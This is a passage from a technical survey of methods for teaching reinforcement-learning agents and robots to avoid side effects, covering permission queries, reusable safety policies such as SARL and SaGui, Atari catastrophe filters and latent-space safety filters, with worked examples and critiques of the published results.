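| Adaptive states, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 2.56 |
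| Reward inference | 5.00 | 2.64 |

Picking the states at random tripled the penalty without making the work noticeably easier, so choosing where to ask was well worth it. Using only demonstrations did almost as badly. The adaptive method's advantage over reward inference is much less certain. The gap is 1.17, the standard error of the adaptive result alone is 1.21, and the paper reports no significance test for penalties.

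People rated the workload of approval at 2.11 and of demonstration at 2.62, the only significant difference between any two formats. But the sessions lasted about an hour, and corrections might feel more tiring to someone who supervised the arm all day.

### Asking permission to change things

A robot can ask which features of a room it may change, rather than whether particular moves are harmful. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) give the example of a robot that has to reach a switch in a building with doors, boxes and a carpet. They start from the rule that a robot should change only the features its user has explicitly permitted it to change. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, the robot first looks for a plan that leaves every uncertain feature alone, and asks questions only if it can't find one. In the 2018 slides,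 this plan is a baseline that the robot can improve on by asking which side effects are allowed.

Most questions may be unnecessary, as the following example shows. A robot earns 20 points for delivering a box and loses 1 for each step. It doesn't know whether the owner would mind a dirty carpet, an open door or a moved vase.

| Plan | What it changes | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go the long way round | Nothing | 12 | 8 |
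| Cross the carpet | Carpet | 7 | 13 |
| Go through the door | Door | 14 | 6 |
| Move the vase, then cross the carpet | Vase and carpet | 9 | 11 |

The door, vase and carpet have eight possible combinations of permissions, but the robot needs to ask only about the carpet. Going through the door is slower than the plan that changes nothing, so permission to open it would be useless. Moving the vase could help only if the robot may also cross the carpet, and in that case leaving the vase alone is faster. If the owner says yes to the carpet, the robot earns 13, and otherwise it earns 8. Adding ten more doors would add no questions unless one of them opened onto a shorter route.

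When several questions matter, Zhang and colleagues choose between them by minimax regret. Regret is the reward the robot loses compared with the best plan the owner would have allowed, and the robot asks the question that minimizes the largest possible regret. Suppose moving only the vase opened a route worth 10 points, and the robot could ask one question. If it asks about the carpet, it could lose at most 2 points, which happens if the owner refuses but would have let it move the vase. If it asks about the vase, it could lose 5, which happens if the owner refuses but would have let it cross the carpet, so the robot should ask about the carpet.

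Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, study a robot that knows of no safe plan. The robot asks questions until it finds one or proves that none exists. The aim is to ask as few questions as possible on average. If the long way round is blocked and every remaining route crosses the carpet, one refusal to let the robot cross the carpet proves that it can't do the task safely. Zhang and colleagues report that their method needs fewer questions than simple greedy rules and less computation than trying every possibility.

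These savings depend on having a good list of features, because no one will be asked about a harm that isn't on the list. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that the method doesn't distinguish between mild and severe side effects, and that the robot gives up on the task if it can't avoid them. Giving up is reasonable when the harm would be serious, but most owners would accept a small mark on the carpet to get their delivery.

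### Why stalled progress is a poor reason to ask

Another way to ask fewer questions is to ask only when the agent seems to be struggling. SPARQ, a query rule for reinforcement learning with a person in the loop, has the agent ask for feedback when its progress on the task stalls. This makes sense for teaching the task, since an agent that has stopped improving probably needs help and one that is still improving may not.

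Waiting for an agent to stall before asking people about its behavior makes much less sense for side effects. The task reward doesn't depend on whether the vase is whole, so progress measured by that reward doesn't measure the damage. In the vase world, the agent that ignored side effects reached its goal at an average cost of 36.0, compared with 54.5 for the agent that knew all the penalties. Judged by progress alone, the agent that breaks vases is better, and the rule might never ask about it. The same rule could ask many questions about a careful robot that was slow only because it was going around the vase.

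Freeway is an exception because being hit by a car, which counts as a severe side effect, also pushes the chicken back. The agent that ignored side effects had a task cost of 61,661, compared with about 1,727 for adaptive selection, so a lack of progress would have been an excellent warning. It would also help detect a robot that gets stuck on the furniture, but not one that knocks over a vase and keeps going.

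Novelty sampling, which selects what to show an evaluator in RLSF, doesn't have this problem, because a room with a broken vase is a new state however well the delivery is going. Adaptive feedback selection avoids it too, because each round includes at least one question about every cluster. The evaluator would be asked about vases from the start, even if the robot delivered every box on time.

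## Training one safety policy and reusing it across tasks

Well-chosen questions reduce the number of labels needed for one agent, but a household that wants different robots to deliver boxes, water plants and sweep floors would need a new round of questions for each. Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL), which Miret and colleagues tested in SafeLife, trains a separate safety policy that learns only to avoid side effects. Other agents then learn their tasks with a penalty for choosing actions differently from the safety policy. Computing this penalty requires no further judgement of harm, so one safety policy can guide many agents.

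### How the two policies train

Call the task agent A and the safety policy Z. In any state, each policy gives a probability to every possible action. A minimises

L + β · dist( P_A, P_Z )

where L is A's ordinary loss on its task, P_A and P_Z are the two sets of probabilities, dist measures how far apart they are, and β sets the strength of Z's influence. The side-effect score doesn't appear in this formula because it affects A only through Z. The usual penalised reward, r − λc, needs a value of c for every step A takes.

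Training alternates between the two policies. A plays some SafeLife levels and records its steps and task rewards, while Z plays its own levels. The program computes both policies' action probabilities and the distance between them, then uses PPO to update A on the combined loss. After several of these updates, Z plays again and receives a side-effect score for every step, and PPO updates Z with that score as its only reward. Z's updates don't depend on A or A's task, so a trained Z can be reused with another agent.

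Miret and colleagues write the PPO loss in the form that Schulman and colleagues maximise, so a programmer has to flip its sign before adding the penalty. A higher side-effect score also has to lower Z, since lower scores are better.

A more serious worry is that the easiest way to avoid side effects is to do nothing. In a level that never changes by itself, standing still is a perfect policy for Z, and imitating it would keep A from doing its task. PPO's entropy bonus, a small reward for spreading probability over several actions, may help by encouraging Z to try all the harmless moves and avoid only the harmful ones. But Miret and colleagues don't report how Z behaved on its own, so it is unclear whether it did.

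A later method called SaGui, short for "safe guide", addresses this problem. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023), a safety policy for simulated robots earned an extra reward for the distance it moved at each step. The paper compares this policy with one trained only to act as randomly as possible within the safety limit. The second policy was also safe, but it explored little of the map, and agents that learned from it needed more practice to do their tasks well.

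### Measuring the distance between policies

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q), which adaptive feedback selection uses to compare labels, is an awkward measure for SARL because it can be infinite and changes when p and q swap places. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each policy with their average:

JS(p, q) = ½ D(p ‖ m) + ½ D(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q)

Suppose a robot can go through the vase, wait or take a detour. A gives these actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and Z gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The average is 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so

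D(P_A ‖ m) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.253

Z's probabilities are A's in reverse order, so D(P_Z ‖ m) is the same and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.253 nats (using natural logarithms). With β = 0.01, this adds about 0.0025 to A's loss. The divergence is largest when the policies have no actions in common, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.693, so the penalty at this β is at most 0.0069.

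Miret and colleagues state that this divergence satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third policy can't be shorter than the direct path. This is true of its square root but not of the divergence itself. The divergence between "always left" and "always right" is 0.693, but going through an even mixture of the two takes two steps of about 0.216 each, for a total of about 0.431. The mistake doesn't harm SARL, because the penalty only has to be zero for identical policies and grow as they become more different. The square root would be the better choice for mapping the distances between many policies.

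The Jensen–Shannon divergence also doesn't account for how similar two actions are. If Z always turns slightly left, a policy that always turns sharply left and one that always turns right both score 0.693. The Wasserstein distance does account for similarity. It uses the same earth-mover idea as SafeLife's test metric, but moves probability between actions instead of cells between squares. If going through the vase, waiting and taking the detour are at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, turning A's probabilities into Z's requires moving a probability of 0.6 by two positions, so the distance is 1.2.

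The exact Wasserstein distance is usually too hard to compute, so Miret and colleagues used an approximation that turns each policy's behaviour into a distribution over points in an abstract space and measures the distance there. They also tested a simpler Jensen–Shannon version, which did slightly better in the two static tasks.

### What a small β can prevent

The effect of the 0.0025 penalty depends on how much reward is at stake. Suppose A chooses once between going through the vase and taking a detour, and Z goes through the vase 10% of the time. The table shows how often A goes through the vase if it minimises the combined loss with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and β = 0.01. Without the penalty, A would go through the vase every time.

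| Extra reward for going through the vase | How often A does so |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15% |
| 0.01 | 88% |
| 0.1 | Almost 100% |

Z therefore has a strong influence when both routes earn nearly the same reward, and almost none when the harmful route earns 10β more than the other. These figures leave out the entropy bonus and any rescaling of rewards during training, which would change them. But they show that the designer has to choose β, like λ, in proportion to the task's rewards. A β that works for delivering boxes may be too small for a task with larger rewards.

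### On whose states to compare them

The published description of SARL is inconsistent about which states the program uses to compare the two policies. In the figure, Z receives the same state as A and suggests a safe action for it. In the pseudocode, the program computes A's probabilities from the steps A recorded and Z's from the steps Z recorded.

The difference matters for the Jensen–Shannon version. If A is beside the vase and Z is in an empty corner, they may choose different actions for reasons unrelated to the vase, so the figure's method makes more sense here. Separate recordings are easier to justify for the Wasserstein version, which compares summaries of behaviour. It is unclear from the description which method the experiments used.

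Recent evidence from language models favours comparing the policies on the learner's own states. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a frozen teacher, a small language model trained from the start on text rewritten for safety. A student model learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word), either in its own responses or in the teacher's. The team then trained the students further on school mathematics problems, because even harmless training can weaken a model's safety. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the students complied with, as judged by a classifier. All three students also had ordinary safety training.

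| How the student learned | Before the mathematics training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Without a teacher | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| On the teacher's responses | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| On its own responses | 0.16% | 5.16% |

Both students with a teacher seemed very safe at first, but only the one that learned from its own responses stayed fairly safe. Shang and colleagues explain that the teacher's responses may never cover the situations where the student makes mistakes. A robot that learns from recordings of Z could have the same problem, because a good Z stays away from the vase and the recordings would contain few examples of what to do beside it.

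The two methods also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence in opposite directions, so this test doesn't compare the states alone. The transfer was also incomplete. Students from another model family complied with almost 12% of harmful requests after the mathematics training, compared with 17% to 19% without the teacher. When at least a fifth of the later training data was harmful, the student with the teacher was no safer than the one without. All the language-model results come from a single teacher and concern refusing requests, which is quite different from avoiding damage to an environment.

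### Reusing a frozen safety policy

For zero-shot reuse, the designer freezes a trained Z and uses it to guide a new A on another task. The program still needs Z's action probabilities, but training no longer needs side-effect scores. Miret and colleagues say these runs skip lines 13 to 17 of the algorithm, but the published listing has only 16 lines, and Z's updates are in lines 11 to 15. If people gave the scores, following the stated line numbers would waste money, because line 12 would still collect scores that training didn't use.

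The experiments used "prune" tasks, in which the agent removes red cells, and "append" tasks, in which it builds patterns. Each task came in a "still" version, where only the agent changes anything, and a "dynamic" version, where patterns also change by themselves. Miret and colleagues tested the agents on 100 levels not in the training set. They compared SARL with PPO agents that had a side-effect penalty subtracted from their reward.

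β was 0.01 when Z trained alongside A and 0.005 when Z was frozen, and the baseline's penalty setting was 0.3. These values were the same in all four tasks. The dynamic tasks used the most demanding transfer available, since both the task and the environment's behaviour were new to Z. The Z that guided agents in append-dynamic had been trained on prune-still, and the Z that guided agents in prune-dynamic had been trained on append-still.

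| Task | Penalty baseline | SARL with a frozen Z |
|---|---|---|
| Prune-still | As fast as SARL, with slightly lower performance and slightly fewer side effects | About the same as with a Z trained alongside A |
| Append-still | Similar performance and side effects, but slightly slower than the Jensen–Shannon version | About the same as with a Z trained alongside A |
| Prune-dynamic | Failed to learn the task and caused very few side effects | Learned the task, with better speed and performance than the baseline |
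| Append-dynamic | About the same as SARL with a frozen Z | Slower than with a Z trained alongside A, with slightly lower performance |

In prune-dynamic, the baseline agent stayed safe by doing very little, so it would have looked successful if only side effects were compared. SARL avoided this failure even when Z came from a different task in a static world. This is the paper's best result for reuse.

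The baseline may have failed only because its penalty was too large for that task. SafeLife's training penalty also counts changes the agent didn't cause, which ruined performance on the exit-finding task that Wainwright and Eckersley tested. A safety policy Z trained in a still level avoids this problem because the agent causes every change there. This may be an advantage of reuse, since harm is easier to judge in a simple environment than in a busy one.

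### Missing comparisons

The experiments didn't include a PPO agent with no safety penalty, so they don't show how much of SARL's safety came from Z. With β = 0.005, the Jensen–Shannon penalty could never exceed 0.0035. SARL's side effects were close to the baseline's in three of the four tasks, which suggests that Z had some effect, but the baseline's penalty of 0.3 may not have reduced side effects much either. Replacing Z with an untrained policy or one that always stands still would have shown whether A benefited from what Z had learned about harm or only from being held back.

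The choice of settings makes the results harder to interpret. Miret and colleagues say the outcome depended strongly on β and on the baseline's penalty. They reported the settings they judged to best combine performance with few side effects, and they suggest that later work map the whole trade-off. The frozen Z also had half the β of the Z trained alongside A, so any difference between the two could come from the freezing or from the lower β.

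The team chose the best version of each agent by its episode length on the same 100 test levels they used for the results. This probably makes the agents look somewhat faster than they would be on new levels.

Miret and colleagues designed SARL to work with any side-effect metric, but they tested it only with scores computed by a program, which is the largest gap in the evidence about human labels. They also did not count how many scores reuse saved. If people had to judge the side effects, choosing β would take a lot of human labelling, because the designer has to look at side effects to decide which value is best.

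### Later safety policies that guide other learners

SaGui is the closest later test of the idea. Yang and colleagues trained a safety policy, the guide, in a controlled environment that penalised unsafe behaviour but gave no task reward. The frozen guide then helped a new agent, the student, learn to reach a goal among obstacles. As in SARL, the student is penalised for differing from the guide. But SaGui's equivalent of β rises when the student breaks the safety limit and falls as it becomes safer, so the student eventually stops imitating the guide and concentrates on its task.

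The guide also acts as a rescuer. The student controls the robot at the start of each episode, and the guide takes over after the first unsafe event for the rest of the episode.

Yang and colleagues compared SaGui with several other methods in three navigation environments, using ten random seeds. Only SaGui and a method with access to an expert already trained on the target task stayed within the safety limit throughout training. Starting the student as a copy of a pre-trained safe policy was not enough to keep it within the limit, and sometimes made things worse. When the guide collected all the training data, the student never learned a safe and effective policy, which is further evidence that a learner needs experience of the states its own actions lead to.

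A guide that is safe in its original environment provably stays safe in the new one under three assumptions. The two environments must have the same actions, the new safety limit must not be stricter than the original, and details the guide can't detect must not affect future costs. The third assumption would fail in a room with a glass table if the guide couldn't distinguish the table from open floor.

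*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to changing lanes on a simulated motorway. The safety policy again learned without the target task's reward, and its driving was mediocre. The table gives results in medium traffic. The cost measures how much the car violated a minimum time gap to other vehicles.

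| Policy | Reward | Cost | Episodes with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policy alone | 30.37 | 0.25 | 1% |
| Student before training | 16.29 | 1.96 | 75% |
| Student after training | 47.34 | 0.11 | 1% |
| Safety policy retrained directly on the task | 44.62 | 0.84 | 3% |

The trained student earned far more reward than its guide and had a lower cost. Reducing the guide's involvement as the student improved was important for safety. When Huang and colleagues used a fixed rule for when the guide should take over, the student crashed in 6% of episodes and its cost rose to 0.28. SARL keeps β fixed throughout training, so it may lose some performance by imitating Z for too long. The SaGui and lane-changing studies share an author, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

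Neither method would save many human labels. Both need a cost for every step in the new task, to decide when the guide should take over and how much weight to give it. In the experiments, a program supplied that cost. If a person had to supply it, reusing the guide would prevent accidents and speed up training, but each new task would still need a full set of judgements. SARL's fixed β is cruder but needs none of these judgements.

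Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, reuse a prediction of danger rather than a policy. Their model estimates how many steps an agent is likely to be from the next unsafe state, and the agent receives this estimate as part of its observation. They trained the model on a task in which a simulated robot pressed buttons in a set order, then froze it for a task in which the robot had to reach a goal. They report that the safety information transferred well. Receiving the estimate does not push the agent to imitate a policy that does nothing, but the agent still needs a separate incentive to avoid harm. In these experiments the incentive was a limit on the true cost, so the new task again required a cost signal.

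An agent can learn a reusable policy without any safety labels. In *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues start with several tasks that an agent has already learned. They calculate how much worse each action in each state is than the best available action under each task's reward. They then train a new policy with a negative reward for actions that are much worse in every task, and this policy discourages later agents from trying those actions.

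This works well for preventing collisions with walls, which slow the robot down whatever its goal. It won't prevent broken vases or most other side effects, because they don't reduce the reward in any of the tasks.

In *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024), people write the safety rules. A small program called a finite-state machine checks the agent's behaviour against the rules and rewards it accordingly. Omi and colleagues report that a model trained on several sets of rules can adapt to a new set with only a few training examples. This approach replaces labelling with design work, which is worthwhile when someone can write the rule down, but many side effects are hard to specify in advance.

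### How many labels reuse could save

Suppose people want to train agents for K tasks, and learning to avoid side effects takes N human labels per task. Separate training costs K × N labels. With a reusable safety policy, people give N labels once and then n labels per task to check that the new agent behaves safely, so the total is

N + K × n

For K = 10, N = 2,000 and n = 100, separate training takes 20,000 labels and reuse takes 3,000. At 30 seconds per label, labelling takes 167 hours with separate training and 25 hours with reuse.

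Z can't learn directly from 2,000 labels, because PPO needs a score for every step and may need millions of steps. People would first have to use the labels to train a cost function, such as the one in RLSF, which could then score each step of Z's training. 2,000 labels is plausible for RLSF if one label per episode is enough.

But a designer with a cost function could also reuse it directly, as Chirra and colleagues did when they transferred theirs from a simple robot to a four-legged one. This would need the same number of labels, and a cost function can work for a robot with a different body, while Z can only guide agents that have the same actions. A cost function also penalises only what it classes as harmful, while Z pulls A away from any behaviour that Z wouldn't choose, including useful work. Z's main advantage is that it has already learned which actions lead to harm several steps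 later, so A doesn't have to cause damage to learn this. None of the studies of reusable safety policies compares the two options with the same set of labels.

Reuse saves labels when K is greater than N/(N − n). With these numbers the threshold is about 1.05, so reuse already saves labels by the second task. The table shows how the totals change under less favourable assumptions.

| Situation | Labels for separate training | Labels with reuse |
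|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks, as in the example | 20,000 | 3,000 |
| Only one task | 2,000 | 2,100 |
| Z needs 5,000 labels to cover the whole environment | 20,000 | 6,000 |
| Three of the ten agents fail the check and need 2,000 new labels each | 20,000 | 9,000 |
| People judge 3,000 episodes of every finished agent, however it was trained | 50,000 | 32,000 |

The last row matters most for rare but serious harms. Showing that an agent does harm in fewer than 0.1% of episodes still takes about 3,000 checks that find no harm, however the agent was trained. Reuse then saves only 36% of the labels, compared with 85% in the original example.

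The formula also assumes that the same things are harmful in every task. A Z trained on one owner's judgements may be wrong for another owner who minds different things. A side effect is a change that the task did not require, so a change that is harmful in one task can be the purpose of another. A safety policy trained never to touch the vase would help a robot that delivers boxes or sweeps the floor, but it would hinder one that has to pack the vase for a house move.

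## Safety filters that guard any agent in an environment

A safety filter sits between an agent and its environment, checks every action the agent proposes, and replaces the unsafe ones. It can do this even after training ends, whereas a safety policy that guides training affects an agent only through what the agent learns and can't block its later actions. The filter requires the current state and the proposed action, but no information about the agent or its task. People can therefore train a filter to recognize harm once and use it to guard many agents in the same environment.

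### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

Saunders and colleagues trained such a filter for Atari games, a classifier that took over from a human overseer. The overseer, a member of the team, first watched a slowed-down game for 4.5 hours and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one. The agent received a penalty each time it proposed a catastrophic action. The classifier then blocked these actions alone for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game at normal speed.

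In Pong, the filter replaced any move into the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen with "up". In Space Invaders, the catastrophe was shooting the player's own defensive barriers, so the filter let the agent move but not fire. In Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, and the filter made the agent choose again until the classifier accepted its choice.

The classifier gives each action a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the filter blocks an action. Missing a catastrophe is much worse than blocking a harmless move, so the team suggests starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless moves, and raising it until the agent can learn the game.

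In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without causing a catastrophe, while agents with no oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game. Road Runner was only a partial success. After the team corrected the training labels, the filter reduced deaths from one in 200 frames without oversight to one in 10,000. Catastrophes in Road Runner are more varied than in the other two games, and the classifier made errors in states unlike those in its training data.

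Saunders and colleagues then reused the Pong classifier, without new labels, on agents with different network designs, one with a different learning algorithm, and one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The filter blocked every catastrophe, and all the agents still mastered the game. The agent that sought out catastrophes makes this a demanding test, but the forbidden zone in Pong looks much the same whichever agent is playing.

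A filter that guards many agents also needs labels from places that its first agent avoids. In Space Invaders, the agent learned to stay left of the leftmost barrier, where it received no penalties, so the overseer saw no shots at the other two barriers for many episodes. Saunders and colleagues estimated that labelling enough of those shots would have taken about 70 hours. They avoided this by starting some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

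### Why the filter has to stay on

An agent may still need a filter after it has been trained to avoid harm. Saunders and colleagues tested this by training agents in three games, with human blocking at first and then only with a penalty for each catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was more than the agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agents still caused catastrophes in all three games, at a low rate that did not seem to be falling to zero.

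In Pong, the agent probably kept attempting catastrophes because it forgot how bad they were. A careful agent rarely experiences a catastrophe, so its recent training data contain few examples. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. An agent that was still learning attempted about 0.012 catastrophes per episode, which the filter blocked. The rate fell to 0.003 with learning switched off, and to zero when the agent also always chose its most probable action.

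This is a good argument for keeping a filter in place while an agent is still learning. It is weaker for a finished agent, since the Pong agent made no attempts once it stopped learning and acting at random. An agent that learned caution from a safety policy could forget that caution in the same way if it later trained on its task without the policy.

### Harm that begins before anyone can see it

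The Atari filter only works if a change at the last moment can prevent the harm, and Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that can be prevented this way. Many harms have to be prevented earlier. For example, once a robot has pushed a vase past its balance point, it may have no way to stop the vase from breaking, so a useful filter has to block the push.

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a filter for such cases that works from camera images. In their main experiment, a robot arm had to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. A person can easily see spilled sweets on the table, but it would be extremely difficult to write equations for how a gripper, a soft bag and loose sweets move together.

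The method, called a latent safety filter, starts with a world model. An encoder compresses the camera images and the readings of the arm's position into a latent state z, which is a list of numbers. A transition model predicts the next latent state for any action. The world model learns to predict what comes next in recordings of the robot, so this stage requires no human labels.

A person then marks the recorded frames in which a failure is visible. A small neural network learns a margin function ℓ(z) from these labels, which is positive for safe states and negative for failures. The states with a negative margin make up the failure set. Training pushes the margin of each safe example above a small number δ and the margin of each failure below −δ, which keeps the network from outputting zero for every state.

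The margin only shows whether a failure has already happened. To find out whether one is inevitable, the program calculates a value function V from the safety Bellman equation:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

where z′ is the state that the world model predicts after action a. The value of a state is the lowest margin the robot will pass through from then on if it does its best to stay safe. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a later success can make up for earlier harm. Here the minimum is what counts, and nothing that happens later can raise it.

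The next table works this out for the vase, with invented margins.

| Situation | Margin ℓ | Best value the robot can reach next | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase upright, robot beside it | 1 | 1, by backing away | 1 |
| Vase tipping past its balance point | 0.6 | −1 | −1 |
| Vase broken | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A person only has to label the broken vase as a failure. The equation gives the tipping vase a value of −1 because it will break whatever the robot does. If the robot is beside the upright vase and proposes to push it, the filter predicts a state with a value of −1 and blocks the push. The fallback policy then chooses the action that leads to the state with the highest value, which here is backing away.

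An exact solution is out of the question for real images, since a latent state in the Skittles experiment contains nearly 100,000 numbers. Nakamura and colleagues used reinforcement learning to approximate V and the fallback policy together. They trained on a slightly modified equation,

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

with γ = 0.9999, because a γ below 1 guarantees that the equation has a single solution that repeated updates approach. All of this practice takes place in the world model's predictions, so the real robot doesn't spill anything while the filter is learning.

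When the robot is working, the filter predicts the state that each proposed action would lead to. If the value of that state is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. In the Skittles experiment, the filter ran 15 times a second with a threshold of 0.3, which left some room for errors in V.

People mark failures, but they don't have to label which actions are dangerous or show the robot how to recover, because the world model predicts the consequences of each action and the Bellman equation works backwards from the marked failures. Neither the model nor the equation uses the task reward, so the same filter can guard any policy that controls the same robot. Unlike SARL's penalty, the filter lets the agent take any action it classifies as safe.

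### Two and a half hours of labels

For the Skittles experiment, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 short attempts. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, picked up the bag without spilling in 150, and spilled sweets in the other 150. One of the researchers labelled all the recordings in about 2.5 hours, or seven seconds each. This was quick because a spill can't be undone, so the labeller only had to find the frame where it began. Earlier frames counted as safe and later ones as failures. The shortcut wouldn't work for reversible harm, such as a box that blocks a door until the robot moves it.

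The team applied the finished filter, without new labels, to a person controlling the arm remotely. When the operator held the bag by its closed end and pulled up sharply, the filter overrode the movement. It slowed the operator down when the bag moved from side to side and did not interfere when the operator lifted the bag safely by the open end.

The same filter also guarded two policies that had learned from human demonstrations of lifting the bag. The weaker policy had learned from unsafe lifts, which the team recorded with the bag sealed so that nothing could fall out.

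| Policy | Runs with a spill, no filter | Runs with a spill, with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from unsafe lifts | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Learned from safe lifts | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

Three of the four remaining spills with the weaker policy were of a single sweet, and the fourth was 24% of the bag. Without the filter, this policy often spilled about 85% of the bag. The improvement is unlikely to be chance, but 15 runs are too few to measure the remaining risk precisely, so the true spill rate with the filter could be anywhere from about 8% to 55%. The second row matters too, because a filter that stopped every lift would also prevent spills.

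Simulated tests, in which the simulator supplied the labels, show how much accuracy is lost by using images. In one test, a car had to avoid an obstacle, and an exact calculation had identified 250 starting points from which it could stay safe. The fallback policy trained on images kept the car safe when it started from 240 of these points, while a policy given the car's exact position did so from 246.

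In another test, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, while the margin function turned negative only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20%, and the arm completed the task in all the remaining runs. A competing filter estimated each action's risk of failure and rejected those above a chosen limit. It reduced falls to 28% of runs with a 10% limit and to 22% with a 5% limit, but at 5% the arm failed to lift the block in 70% of runs.

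The filter can only prevent failures that the world model can predict. When the team trained the car's world model on recordings without right turns, the filter classed a state as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. The model also needs recordings of failures, such as broken vases, to predict them.

A test with other sweets shows that a filter's ability to recognise harm and its ability to predict movement can fail separately. The filter still prevented spills when the Skittles bag was a different colour or the table had a black cloth on it, but it failed with bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues think that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but that the transition model had never learned how a stiff bag moves. If so, the filter would need new recordings for M&M's but perhaps few new labels, because spilled sweets look much the same.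 Some later filters also estimate how uncertain the world model is.

### Correcting an action instead of overriding it

A filter that hands control to its fallback policy can keep a robot safe and still ruin its work. The fallback policy has no interest in lifting the bag, so an arm that keeps triggering it may never finish. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, proposed LatentCBF, a filter that looks for a safe action close to the one the robot wanted to take. It tries out thousands of possible actions in about ten milliseconds and considers only those that satisfy

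Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α ( Q(z, a_safe) − ε )

Here Q(z, a) is the value the robot can expect if it takes action a in state z, a_safe is the fallback policy's action, and ε is again a small allowance for errors. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the robot may approach danger. If ε is 0, α is 0.9 and a_safe has a value of 0.8, the filter accepts any action with a value of at least 0.72. If the proposed lift scores 0.5, the filter might choose a similar movement that slides the bag along the table.

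This only works if the values of different actions differ meaningfully. A margin function trained on yes-or-no labels tends to jump between extremes at the edge of the failure set, which makes the value function jump too. Almost every action then looks equally safe until the robot is about to cause a spill. Nakamura and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the steepness of the value function is at most a constant times the steepness of the margin function, so a smoother margin leads to a smoother value.

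A penalty during training smooths the margin by controlling its slope along straight lines between safe examples and failures. This produces a graded warning from the same yes-or-no human labels as before, so no one has to judge how close each frame is to a spill. However, the grades reflect distance in the latent space, so they don't show how much people would mind the harm.

The team tested the filters with a learned lifting policy from three starting positions, with 20 trials each. A "stall" means the arm spilled nothing but never lifted the bag.

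| Filter | Spill | Stall | Safe lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching to the fallback policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF without the smoother margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter and the unsmoothed filter both replaced every spill with a stall. LatentCBF more than doubled the number of safe lifts, but it still stalled in 60% of trials from the hardest starting position. Sixty trials without a spill are compatible with a true spill rate of up to 5%, even if the trials are independent, and they provide little evidence about other starting positions.

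In a simulated driving task, LatentCBF's reported corrections were 45% smaller than those of a switching filter with the new, smoother value function. That switching filter made larger corrections than the older version, and LatentCBF's corrections were about 27% smaller than the older version's. All of these filters kept the car safe in at least 97% of runs.

The improvement makes the filter somewhat less reusable. A value function trained only on the fallback policy's actions gives poor estimates for a task policy's actions, so half of the runs used to train LatentCBF's value function came from a task policy. A version trained without those runs moved the arm erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of trials in a separate test. Guarding a very different policy may therefore require retraining the value function. This takes computing time but no human labels, because the margin function and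 the world model stay the same.

### Setting the constraint with a picture

Each kind of filter protects against one fixed type of failure. An owner who wants to keep a different part of the table clear needs new labels and a new value function. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) trained a filter whose constraint the user sets with a picture of an outcome to avoid. The filter then keeps the robot away from states that resemble that outcome.

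A small network measures resemblance by converting latent states into vectors that point in similar directions when the outcomes are similar. The margin is the negative of the similarity between the current state and the image of the failure. During training, the program repeatedly picks a random image from the robot's recordings and treats it as the failure, so one value function learns to avoid many different outcomes, with the image specifying which one to avoid.

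The designer also has to set a threshold for how much resemblance is too much. Agrawal and colleagues do this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples. Suppose people have identified 999 pairs of images that show the same failure, and the designer wants to recognise at least 90% of future pairs. The threshold is the similarity that 900 of the 999 pairs reach. The 90% guarantee assumes that future pairs come from the same source as the labelled ones. It also covers only the measure of similarity, so errors in the value function could still let the robot get too close.

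In the hardware test, a person used a robot arm to sweep chocolates across a table with a brush, and a picture of chocolates in the wrong place set the forbidden region. The team recorded 1,300 attempts but labelled only 300 of them to train the similarity measure. They used another 4,000 labelled images to set the threshold. The labels were measurements of the chocolates' positions, not judgements of harm. After this setup, each new rule took only one picture.

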